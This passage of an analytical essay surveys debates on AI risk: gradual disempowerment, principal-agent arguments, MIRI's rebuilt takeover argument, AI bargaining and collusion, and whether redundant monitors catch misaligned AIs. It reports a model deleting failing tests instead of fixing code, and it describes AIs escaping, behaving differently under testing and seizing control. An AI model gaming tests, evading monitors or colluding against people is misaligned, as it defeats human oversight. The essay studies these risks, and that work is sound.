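Each loss also makes the next one harder to resist. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI and share out the money, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. They could try to protect themselves by voting, but AI companies will have a lot of money to spend on lobbying, and AI-made media will influence what voters want. A country that holds back on AI to protect its citizens may also lose ground to countries that don't.

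No AI has to plan any of this, because companies want profits, governments want security, and many individuals like their AI companions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Their own suggestions, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, would mostly delay it.

### Where the scenarios agree with Hanson

| | How many AIs | How fast | Whether AIs seek power together | How people lose influence |
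|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Many narrow services | Possibly very fast | No | They needn't |
| Christiano, whimper | Many, throughout society | Probably years, perhaps few | No | AI pursues measurable goals that drift away from what people want |
| Christiano, bang | Many, throughout society | Years of good behaviour, then a sudden failure | Separately, but at the same time | AIs stop obeying when people can't recover |
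| Critch | Many automated companies | Years in the slow version | No | Competition favours companies that leave people out |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Many, throughout society | Gradual | Not necessarily | Institutions stop needing people |

The first half of each of these scenarios fits Hanson's view. Improvements come from many places and spread widely, companies compete for customers, and AI enters the economy one job at a time. Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of brain emulations, on the advantages of workers that an employer can copy. In that book, competition produces a population of mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, who work too fast for ordinary humans to keep up.

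The scenarios also reflect some of Hanson's pessimism about culture. In essays from 2023 and 2024, he argued that human cultures face much less selection than they used to, so societies can adopt harmful habits without losing out to others. He thinks this "cultural drift" could be catastrophic. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about culture that AIs produce.

The disagreement is about what happens in the second half. Hanson expects people to notice problems and correct them. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he said concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late, and he doubted that anything big needed coordination far in advance. Christiano gave one reason for doubt that same year, which is that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for a large one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*,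 the signs may be easy to see, but people have less power to act on them each year.

Hanson also expects law and property rights to protect people from richer, smarter AIs, and he has some reason from economics to think that smart agents serve the people they work for well.

### Whether cleverer agents are worse agents

Two months after writing about Drexler, Hanson answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Having told Yudkowsky that foom didn't fit what economists know about growth, he now objected that Christiano's scenario didn't fit what they know about agents, meaning people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent often knows things the employer doesn't, and can use this to earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

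Suppose a project earns its owner 100 if it succeeds. It has an 80% chance of success if the manager works hard, which costs the manager 10 in effort, and a 40% chance otherwise. The owner can't see how hard the manager works and can't impose a fine for failure. A bonus of 25 for success is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, because working hard raises the manager's expected bonus from 10 to 20. After the cost of effort, the manager gains 10 on average, which is the rent. The owner keeps 60 on average, compared with 70 if the owner could check the manager's effort and 40 with no bonus.

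The owner and the manager therefore both gain from the arrangement. If the stakes double, so do the owner's profit and the manager's rent. Hanson thought AI would probably work like this, with people and AIs both gaining more as AI becomes more capable. He pointed out that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely clever, yet still find that the rents are modest. A twelve-year-old king looking for ministers wouldn't obviously be worse off with clever ones. Hanson thought anyone who expected AI to be radically different had to explain why.

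*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, tried to do so. Christiano gave the main answer, saying he didn't expect unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AIs richer as a group, and they could later use their wealth in ways people wouldn't like. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to a conflict.

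For example, suppose that people own 100 units of wealth and AIs own one, and that people's wealth grows by 5% a year and AIs' by 15%. After 51 years, people will be twelve times as rich, but AIs will own slightly more than half of everything, so people will no longer have majority control. Hanson had written in his post that the possibility of AIs one day controlling most capital was a well-known concern, but not Christiano's. After Christiano's clarification, it looks like a large part of what he feared.

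Another answer is that the models assume the employer knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the manager in the example finds a method that takes the same effort and guarantees success, but causes 1,000 units of damage that the owner never thought of. The manager now gets the bonus of 25 for certain and ends up 15 ahead instead of 10, so the contract meant to encourage hard work also encourages the harmful method. Daniel Garrett, an economist consulted for the 2020 post, said that models in which the employer overlooks some of the agent's options get little attention because their conclusion is obvious. Economists haven't shown that such cases can't happen.

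Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, which may not be true if the agent is more powerful than the court. They rarely pair a clever agent with a less capable employer. Davidson and his co-author found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent.

Hanson replied in the comments that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if this caused most real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it, so critics had to claim that AI would be different in kind or scale. He also said that anyone can dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions. He denied having called the economic research strong evidence against Christiano, and explained that he had only said who had the burden of proof.

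The 2020 post replied that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would make the difference in scale fairly natural. That helps Yudkowsky's scenario more than Christiano's, because in a slow transition people would have time to learn what their AIs can do. But Hanson's example of the young king is less reassuring than he suggests. Although clever ministers have sometimes served child kings very well, some regents have kept the throne for themselves.

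### Law, values and descendants

Hanson's trust in law is older than any of these scenarios. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a survey of his writing on AI, starts its list with an October 2009 post called "Prefer Law to Values". In it, he argued that living among much more capable robots would be like retiring to a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell, and cares more that the locals respect her savings than that they share her values. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people can live comfortably on what they own.

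This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to give AIs exactly the right goals. AIs that took people's property would also show one another that property isn't safe. However, legal systems have often protected some groups much better than others. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Indigenous people, and their own property didn't become noticeably less secure.

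The law would also have to last through the very fast growth Hanson forecasts. Even if the economy doubled only once every three months, a thirty-year retirement would cover 120 doublings. By Hanson's figures for hunting, farming and industry, this is several times as many as in all of human history so far. Even a small investment could make someone very rich if the owners of everything else kept honouring it.

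Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with secure property rights and most of the wealth and political power, but still lost power to industrialists. Hanson might answer that the aristocrats' descendants mostly lived well, and that he promises no more than that.

Hanson also expects ems or other kinds of AI to displace biological humans eventually, and he doesn't think this alone would be a catastrophe. He sees AIs as a kind of offspring. Earlier generations would have disliked many of our values, and he sees no good reason for values to stop changing now. He would object to AIs that killed or robbed people, but not to a future in which minds unlike ours do most of the thinking, working and deciding.

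Kulveit and colleagues would object to that future. They say that even if people lived no worse than today, losing the ability to direct resources towards what they care about would be an enormous loss of human potential. Hanson and Kulveit's group could therefore agree on every forecast in the mild version of the scenario and still disagree about whether to prevent it. In the severe version, they disagree about the forecast itself, because Hanson expects law to keep people fed and Kulveit's group doubts that it will.

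David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks attitudes to descendants could become dangerous. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the resources needed to keep one "legacy" human alive might support millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. People might then see keeping humans around as irresponsible. Hanson's view is much milder, since he wants to protect humans' property. But someone who already thinks of AIs as humanity's children has one less reason to object to the view Duvenaud describes.

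### Whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the 2025 paper. He accepted that most people could lose their influence, but thought the story was convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up with nearly all the power, because owners whose AI does what they want are still in charge.

Davidson's economic argument is close to Hanson's. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies, and aligned AIs could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax whatever AIs earned. People with money would decide which films and ideas succeeded. Presidents and chief executives would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal. Davidson guessed that a future where everyone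 loses power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that whether aligned AI prevents gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks disempowerment can still happen if "aligned" means that AI does what its developers want, without resolving their conflicting wishes in some terrible way. He agrees that it can't happen if "aligned" means that AI carries out whatever humanity would want after careful reflection. He also thought Davidson relied too much on property rights and taxes, which only work as long as the state chooses to enforce them.

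Formal ownership may also mean very little. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the thirteenth century, when the king had considerable influence over taxes and could spend the revenue. Kulveit argued that people could come to own the AI economy as the king now owns the tax revenue, in name only. One reader objected that the English example looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible concessions than a quiet drift. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this.

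Kulveit thought that Davidson also misunderstood culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. He gave the example of Elon Musk, whose opinions seem to be influenced by anonymous accounts on his own social network, some run by people in India and Pakistan with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs that produced culture, and that people whose beliefs seriously harmed them would lose influence. He noted that Musk has remained exceptionally productive.

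Davidson and Kulveit's disagreement about governments is the hardest to resolve. Davidson asked how AI could disempower a president who controls it. Kulveit replied that a government's AIs would probably serve the institution, as officials are supposed to, and that the people nominally in charge might end up just approving the AIs' decisions. AIs that obeyed the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson wondered why leaders wouldn't foresee this loss of power and change the AIs' goals. Neither has much evidence, because no government has yet handed over enough of its work to AI.

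Another co-author of the paper said competition could make people give up control knowingly. A leader might agree to let an AI do as it pleases after a hundred years if he could be rich and powerful until then. Davidson said this still involved misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that shared his goals. The co-author answered that aligned AI might exist but perform worse, so anyone who used it would lose to rivals who didn't.

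By this point Davidson and Kulveit were partly arguing about what "misaligned" means. If companies know how to build AI that serves its users' interests but sell something more addictive, Davidson can call the product misaligned, and Kulveit can reply that solving the technical problem didn't help. Either way, the remedy would have to change what companies have an incentive to sell.

Davidson also tried to build the best version of the scenario. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular markets. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend most of the resources they manage on things of no value to people. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, and people adopt ideologies that make this seem acceptable. He found it more convincing than he had expected, though still less likely than a takeover by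 power-seeking AI or by a small group of people.

One of his remaining doubts was whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If millions of AI researchers worked on the problem for years, they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be an ordinary AI takeover. In 2019, Shulman had similarly told Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI. This is a good reason to expect the intermediate stage to be short, unless companies have little incentive to use the better-aligned AI once they have it.

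Because disempowerment would be gradual, Davidson suggested leaving most of the work on it until people can see it happening, and Hanson would agree. Duvenaud himself thinks that the danger of AIs suddenly turning on people is still underfunded, and that researchers have far fewer projects on gradual disempowerment ready to start. But waiting is only sensible if people can still act when the evidence arrives. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even if humanity survives every faster danger, and knows of no good solution.

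Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could start now, including AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A government could also publish how much of its revenue still comes from people's work. If that figure fell sharply while voters could still change policy, Hanson's confidence that problems can be corrected along the way would look much more justified than if voters lost influence too.

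## What remains of the original argument without local foom

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no AI wants power. Yudkowsky's original argument was about an AI that does. He and his colleagues at MIRI still make that argument, but it no longer requires one AI to advance faster than the rest of the world. They restated it in 2025, first in *The Problem* and then in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

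### The rebuilt argument

*The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, rests on four premises: AI won't stop improving at the human level, superintelligent AI will pursue goals, those goals will be the wrong ones, and people won't be able to stop it. None of these premises mentions a single winning project, so some of the five claims in the 2008 argument have held up much better than others.

| Claim in 2008 | In the 2025 version |
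|---|---|
| Feedback: AI improves AI faster and faster | Likely, but not essential |
| Insight: a few deep ideas are enough | Gone |
| Locality: one project keeps its gains | Gone |
| Dominance: the leader can take control of the world | AIs, whether one or many, can overpower people |
| Goals: the winner probably doesn't want what people want | Kept, with a new explanation |

The premise that AI can exceed the human level is the least controversial, and Hanson expected superintelligences too. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the brain, but giving an AI more computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips.

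Bensinger and colleagues use Stockfish, the strongest chess program, to explain why superintelligent AI would pursue goals. Stockfish has no desires in the human sense, but it always keeps playing to win, and if an opponent blocks one plan it finds another. They argue that any AI able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world must work in much the same way, because such projects mostly require getting round obstacles. People who want to switch the AI off or change its goals would then be obstacles too, and money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal.

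*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* objects that this argument moves too quickly from behaviour to goals. An AI that builds stadiums will do many things that look goal-directed, but it doesn't follow that it has a stadium-building goal which leads to disaster unless the goal is exactly right. This is a good objection, since human contractors finish stadiums without trying to seize power. But they hold back because they also care about other things, including staying out of prison, and training may or may not give AIs similar limits. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about wrong goals.

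In 2008, Yudkowsky's default story was that an AI's values would drift as it rewrote itself. Bensinger and colleagues now blame training. Developers reward an AI for what it does, but they can't choose or even see what it ends up wanting. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An AI might behave well throughout training because it has learned to want something that happens to match what its developers intended in training but may not match it elsewhere.

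In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book, Collier finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion about hand-written AI in 2006 and trained AI in 2025. Harms, who works at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replying that drift was never the whole argument, because nobody knew how to write down the right values in the first place. Harms is right, since the AI that fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces goes wrong before it rewrites anything. But drift was a large part of the 2008 story, and Yudkowsky's case is stronger without it, because the new explanation applies to the kind of AI that companies already build.

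The last premise changes from one AI defeating everybody to the AIs defeating people. At a minimum, Bensinger and colleagues imagine the AIs as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as normal, which gives them almost two centuries of thinking every week. They grant that experiments would slow the AIs down, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. They don't expect trade to protect people either. In economic theory, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner, but that doesn't protect the partner when the stronger side would gain more by taking the partner's resources. People had little reason, for example, to keep most of their horses once they had cars.

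Collier doubts that intelligence is the main thing a takeover would need. In her response to Harms, she wrote that biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do the bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If the four premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 97% to give that result. At 80% each, the result would be 41%. The premises aren't independent, but the calculation illustrates how confident MIRI must be in every step, and why someone much less confident would still have a great deal to worry about. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for much more than a 10% chance of ruin, and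 that he wasn't disputing a 10% chance. He rejects their near-certainty, but he too wants to slow the intelligence explosion.

### Where speed still matters

Collier thinks the book depends on a fast takeoff that it hardly defends, but Harms thinks the book doesn't depend on one. In the book's central story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which can't improve itself much until people have lost control. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way on purpose, to show that the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. They add that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. They say in their online supplement that whether one AI will dominate is "a hard call". Harms believes Yudkowsky's best guess is still that the first mover would seize everything in a very rapid takeoff.

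Collier admitted that she had attacked too extreme a version of the claim, but she still thought the story needed a sudden break with the past. In it, Galvanic lets Sable think for sixteen hours one night, and Sable works out how to escape. If Sable is only a stronger version of AIs that people have already studied, she asked, why would nothing they learned help to contain it? Another reader answered that Sable had probably had such thoughts before but hadn't been clever enough to act on them. That makes the story compatible with smooth progress, but it also means that Galvanic's staff had earlier chances to notice what Sable was thinking and must have missed or misread the signs. Real companies might well do the same, but that is much less certain than the book's title suggests.

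*The Problem* relies on speed more openly. Bensinger and colleagues expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which leaves little time to learn from weaker systems. They also reject a policy of waiting to see what happens, because progress is fast and nobody can tell where the point of no return is. They write that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One reader objected that this was false of tasks such as chess, essays and computer code. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was an exaggeration, and said that chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and Go programs about eight.

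AI improved faster at mathematics. Patel, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith, notes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Three years is much longer than Yudkowsky's foom would take, but it gives governments very little time to pass laws and sign treaties.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. MIRI's premises partly support him, since an AI that took ten years to become superintelligent could have goals as bad as one that took ten days. But in ten years people might discover the bad goals and learn how to fix them.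 An explosion would leave much less time for this, though the danger doesn't require one.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a similar point in the comments on *The Problem*. He thinks an AI takeover is about 35% likely, but he expects roughly human-level AI to exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman. He thought an honest account of the risk had to mention those years, even if its writers believed they wouldn't help. He compared leaving them out to warning that someone will invade America's east coast when you have no idea which coast it will be. A contributor to the essay replied that it wasn't clear the slower scenario would be any better, and that the intended readers didn't know the basics of the subject.

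### What disappears with locality

In the 2008 argument, a single agent's goals determined the outcome. With many AIs, a disaster requires something more, such as the AIs acting together or pushing people aside while competing with each other. Beren Millidge contrasts the two futures in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). In the monotheistic future, people have to align a single AI that ends up in charge. In the polytheistic one, many AIs compete and cooperate indefinitely, and may copy themselves until they reach the limits of available resources.

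Without local foom, the argument also loses its claim that there would be almost no warning. Shlegeris listed what people could do with several years of human-level AI: see clearly that AI is a very big deal, study when AIs turn against their developers and test remedies, have the AIs work on alignment research, and use them for jobs too sensitive to trust to a superintelligence. One critic of *The Problem* thought that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. The essay's defenders mostly replied that they had no confidence in anyone's picture of those years, and that the hopeful stories all seemed likely to fail for related reasons.

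MIRI's original plan also depended on local foom. Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, and soon decided that the hard part was making one safe. If foom was local, a small team could reasonably hope to build a self-improving AI with good goals before anyone built a bad one, and that AI would then be strong enough to protect everybody. If five companies build self-improving AIs within months of each other, making one of the AIs safe doesn't make the other four safe.

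Yudkowsky gave up on the plan because he had concluded that alignment was too difficult, not that Hanson was right about locality. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls the post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Part of the old plan survives elsewhere. Millidge thinks the leading Western laboratories are largely trying to slow the race where they can, so that alignment research can catch up before someone builds the AI that ends up in charge.

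MIRI now wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including careful teams, since a careful project that halts by itself doesn't stop careless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost over $200,000, and companies use tens of thousands to train their most advanced models. The limit can work only if dangerous AI needs enough hardware for inspectors to notice, which was Hanson's side of the dispute. It would fail if Yudkowsky had been right in 2008 that a desktop computer might be enough. If Byrnes is right that a gaming computer could train a superintelligence, inspectors would have to search many private homes.

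### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson's advice to wait is much more persuasive without local foom. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that foom was a perfectly plausible reason to start preparing early for anyone who believed in it, since nobody could know when it would come. Even if the average wait is two centuries, there is a half-percent chance of a breakthrough next year, enough to justify some preparation. If progress comes in many small steps, people can judge roughly how far along they are and prepare when the end is closer. Hanson had noticed people distancing themselves from foom but hadn't heard as many new reasons for starting early.

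Hanson also worried about starting too soon, because people who heard alarming predictions about AI for decades before the problem became acute might learn to ignore them.

At the time, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is much less plausible now. He also argued that it makes sense to start building a field of experts when the time this takes roughly matches the time left before they are needed. On current forecasts, that rule implies starting immediately, because training researchers and negotiating treaties both take years.

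The other part of his argument, that people will see problems and correct them, depends on whether warnings come early enough for people to respond, not on his dates. A company that finds its model cheating on tests can retrain it within months. But if governments need five years to agree on how to monitor chips and to put inspectors in place, two years of obvious warning signs won't be enough, however gradual the progress was.

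Bensinger and colleagues propose an "off switch", a middle course between a ban and waiting. Governments would locate the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown. They consider this a first step towards a halt. Someone with Hanson's outlook could accept it because it lets people put off the decision to halt, the most expensive one, until they know more, although governments would still have to start building the off switch before that evidence arrives.

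### Bargains that leave people out

Hanson hoped that AIs would keep a legal order among themselves that would also protect people. Yudkowsky also expects powerful AIs to avoid fighting each other, but by making deals that exclude people. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he thinks each AI would get at least as much of what it values as it could have got through conflict. The best outcome for the AIs would be to read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a single set of goals that reflected the agreement.

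Suppose two AIs want the same 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 30 of them. The first has a 60% chance of winning what is left, so it can expect 42 units from fighting and the second can expect 28. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 and 40. People affect this bargain only through what they could win or damage. The AIs might give up as much as five units to stop people who could still destroy five units' worth of data centres. They would have no reason to offer anything to people who could do no damage, unless at least one AI cared about people.

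The example is awkward for Hanson because people end up with nothing despite peace and secure property. His retiree abroad is safe partly because robbing her would make the locals nervous about their own savings. AIs that could inspect each other's goals wouldn't need to protect human property to feel secure about their own. They could promise to respect one another's property and no one else's, and each could check that the others meant it. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* notes that modern people sometimes worry about rejection by cats but rarely by foragers, and suggests that AIs that can do everything for themselves may similarly stop caring what human employers think.

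But the ideal bargain requires each AI to tell an honest partner from one that plans to cheat. AIs might be unable to do this, since nobody can currently read a neural network's goals from its weights, as MIRI itself insists. If AIs do learn to read each other's goals, people could use the same methods to inspect the AIs, provided they obtained those methods in time.

Drexler has long rejected the idea that advanced AIs would inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he argues that developers can easily create conditions that make collusion difficult, and have practical reasons to do so anyway. For instance, a developer could ask one AI to check another's work without letting either learn who the other is or whether they will interact again. Drexler thinks many imperfectly aligned systems could expose each other's deceptions this way, and be more trustworthy together than any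 one alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, that the stakes would make AIs look unusually hard for a way round such rules. Misaligned AIs that helped people create an aligned superintelligence would lose their chance of getting the universe's resources for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to children asking a city of sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. Drexler's precautions might still work, since AIs with a strong motive to get round them might not find a way. But years of honest work on ordinary jobs would be little evidence of how the same AIs would behave when helping to create an aligned superintelligence.

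Copies of one model might not need to bargain at all. A company that runs a million copies of an AI has a million workers with the same training and probably the same flaws. If one would betray the company in certain circumstances, most of the others probably would too. AIs from different companies offer more protection, but the spillovers that Hanson correctly predicted can weaken it. Companies that borrow each other's methods and train on each other's outputs may also copy each other's mistakes. For example, other companies' models picked up the moods of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney from articles about it.

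### The first failure that matters

Yudkowsky argues that people would still need to get something right the first time even if progress were gradual or there were more AIs. In a comment on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues, he imagined a city that raises dragons. Its people can learn a lot from young dragons, but eventually the dragons are strong enough to burn the city down, and what the people learned has to work on dragons unlike any they have handled before. In his view, this would still be true if the dragons took ten years to grow up instead of a day, or if there were a hundred of them with a hundred owners.

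Shlegeris agreed that people would have to cross this gap but saw no reason to think they would probably fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He thought the important question was how the ability level at which AIs start plotting against people compares with the level at which they could win. If AIs start plotting well before they could win, people can catch weak AIs at it and find out which remedies work. People will also be better placed if plotting starts much later, because they will first have AIs that are smarter than they are and still on their side. Trouble is most likely when the two levels are close together, and when progress is fast, AIs can cross even a large difference in ability in only weeks.

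AI is harder to test than most machines because a clever AI may know whether it has a real chance to take over. Another reader compared this to testing a satellite that runs one program in test mode and a different one in flight, when engineers can test it only in test mode.

Yudkowsky answered Shlegeris with some illustrative numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. People notice twelve of them early and deliberately reproduce another six, which leaves six surprises. The surprises cause a third of their solutions to fail, and everyone dies.

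A reader objected that a two in three chance of each safeguard holding ought to be plenty, because a good design doesn't depend on every part working. If three such safeguards fail independently, all three will hold only 30% of the time, but at least one will hold 96% of the time. The 96% figure is the right one for monitors, because any of them can raise the alarm. But if all three monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the same thing, and the chance that at least one raises the alarm drops towards 67%. Having many AIs therefore helps much more if they are really different from each other.

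Harms makes Yudkowsky's argument using the example of an asteroid that people can try to deflect only once. Earlier space missions would teach them a lot, but they still wouldn't get a second attempt. Collier answered that the argument assumes any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outdo human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and she thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including people with AIs of their own. A world without local foom strengthens her argument, because people would have other strong AIs to respond with. Whether those AIs would help is an open question because of the bargaining argument.

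### Refinement or rescue

Collier's deeper complaint is that MIRI's conclusion hasn't changed since 2008, even though AI has changed completely. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's central claims by revising its other assumptions, as long as the revised theory predicted something new and some of the predictions came true. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, so they proposed another planet, but they never found it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to discoveries, and degenerating if they only explain failures away.

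Tom Adamczewski's 2019 study of arguments for AI risk described a shift of the kind that worries Collier. The early case relied heavily on a sudden jump in capability. Later writers offered reasons for concern that didn't depend on such a jump, but had not yet worked them out in the same detail. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the related criticism that the classic arguments gave too little attention to gradual development, in which engineers have to improve an AI's goals along with its abilities because nobody wants a capable product that does the wrong thing. He has also argued that nobody in the early 2000s should have been very confident of a fast takeoff, since its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible counterarguments.

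The shift looks less suspicious once one asks who changed position. Christiano never held the view that the field is accused of abandoning, and his 2019 arguments weren't an attempt to save it. Even Yudkowsky had said in December 2008 that people would be in danger among many AIs, years before language models gave him any reason to retreat. But members of a movement can still mislead themselves when they agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Hanson wanted to ask people worried about AI what percentage of those who agreed with them did so for the same reasons. If half of them expect one AI to dominate and half expect none to, at least half are wrong about how the danger arises, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

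Some of the rebuilt argument's predictions have done well. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams leans towards scepticism, but thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go rather than the direction. This record supports the premise that AI won't stop at the human level. The gold medal also slightly favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, since Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance by 2025 and Christiano about 8%.

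The premise about wrong goals has also had a success, because training did produce unwanted behaviour, as predicted. Yudkowsky and many others predicted reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, years before it became a practical problem. By 2025 Yudkowsky could point to a version of Claude that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris granted that people had predicted this, but he took it as a sign that they can foresee such problems. He also thought better techniques had since reduced reward hacking even though models had become more capable. The more alarming prediction, that developers won't be able to correct unwanted behaviour in time, is still open.

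Other predictions have done badly. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range. This should have reduced MIRI's confidence somewhat. Someone who gave local foom a 50% chance, and thought disaster was 95% likely with it and 60% likely without it, would put the overall chance of disaster at 78%. If the evidence then cut the chance of local foom to 5%, the overall figure would fall to 62%. To end up above 90%, this person would have to become far more pessimistic about a world without foom.

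Yudkowsky became more pessimistic mainly because he lost hope in alignment research and in people's willingness to take it seriously. That is a legitimate reason, but it is a judgement about researchers, companies and governments, and someone could accept everything he says about superintelligence and still disagree with that judgement. Dropping local foom seems to refine the reasons to worry about AI. But MIRI has remained nearly certain of catastrophe while giving up one of the main claims that supported that certainty, which looks more like an attempt to save the conclusion.

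Shlegeris has said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if each tenfold increase in effective computing power brought strange new failures that researchers couldn't find in weaker models even when they knew what to look for, because he would then start to expect more of them. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have found earlier is irrelevant, because only what they actually anticipate can save them. He may be right, but his answer makes his view harder to test. MIRI could help by publishing, before each new generation of models, a list of the failures it expects developers to miss.
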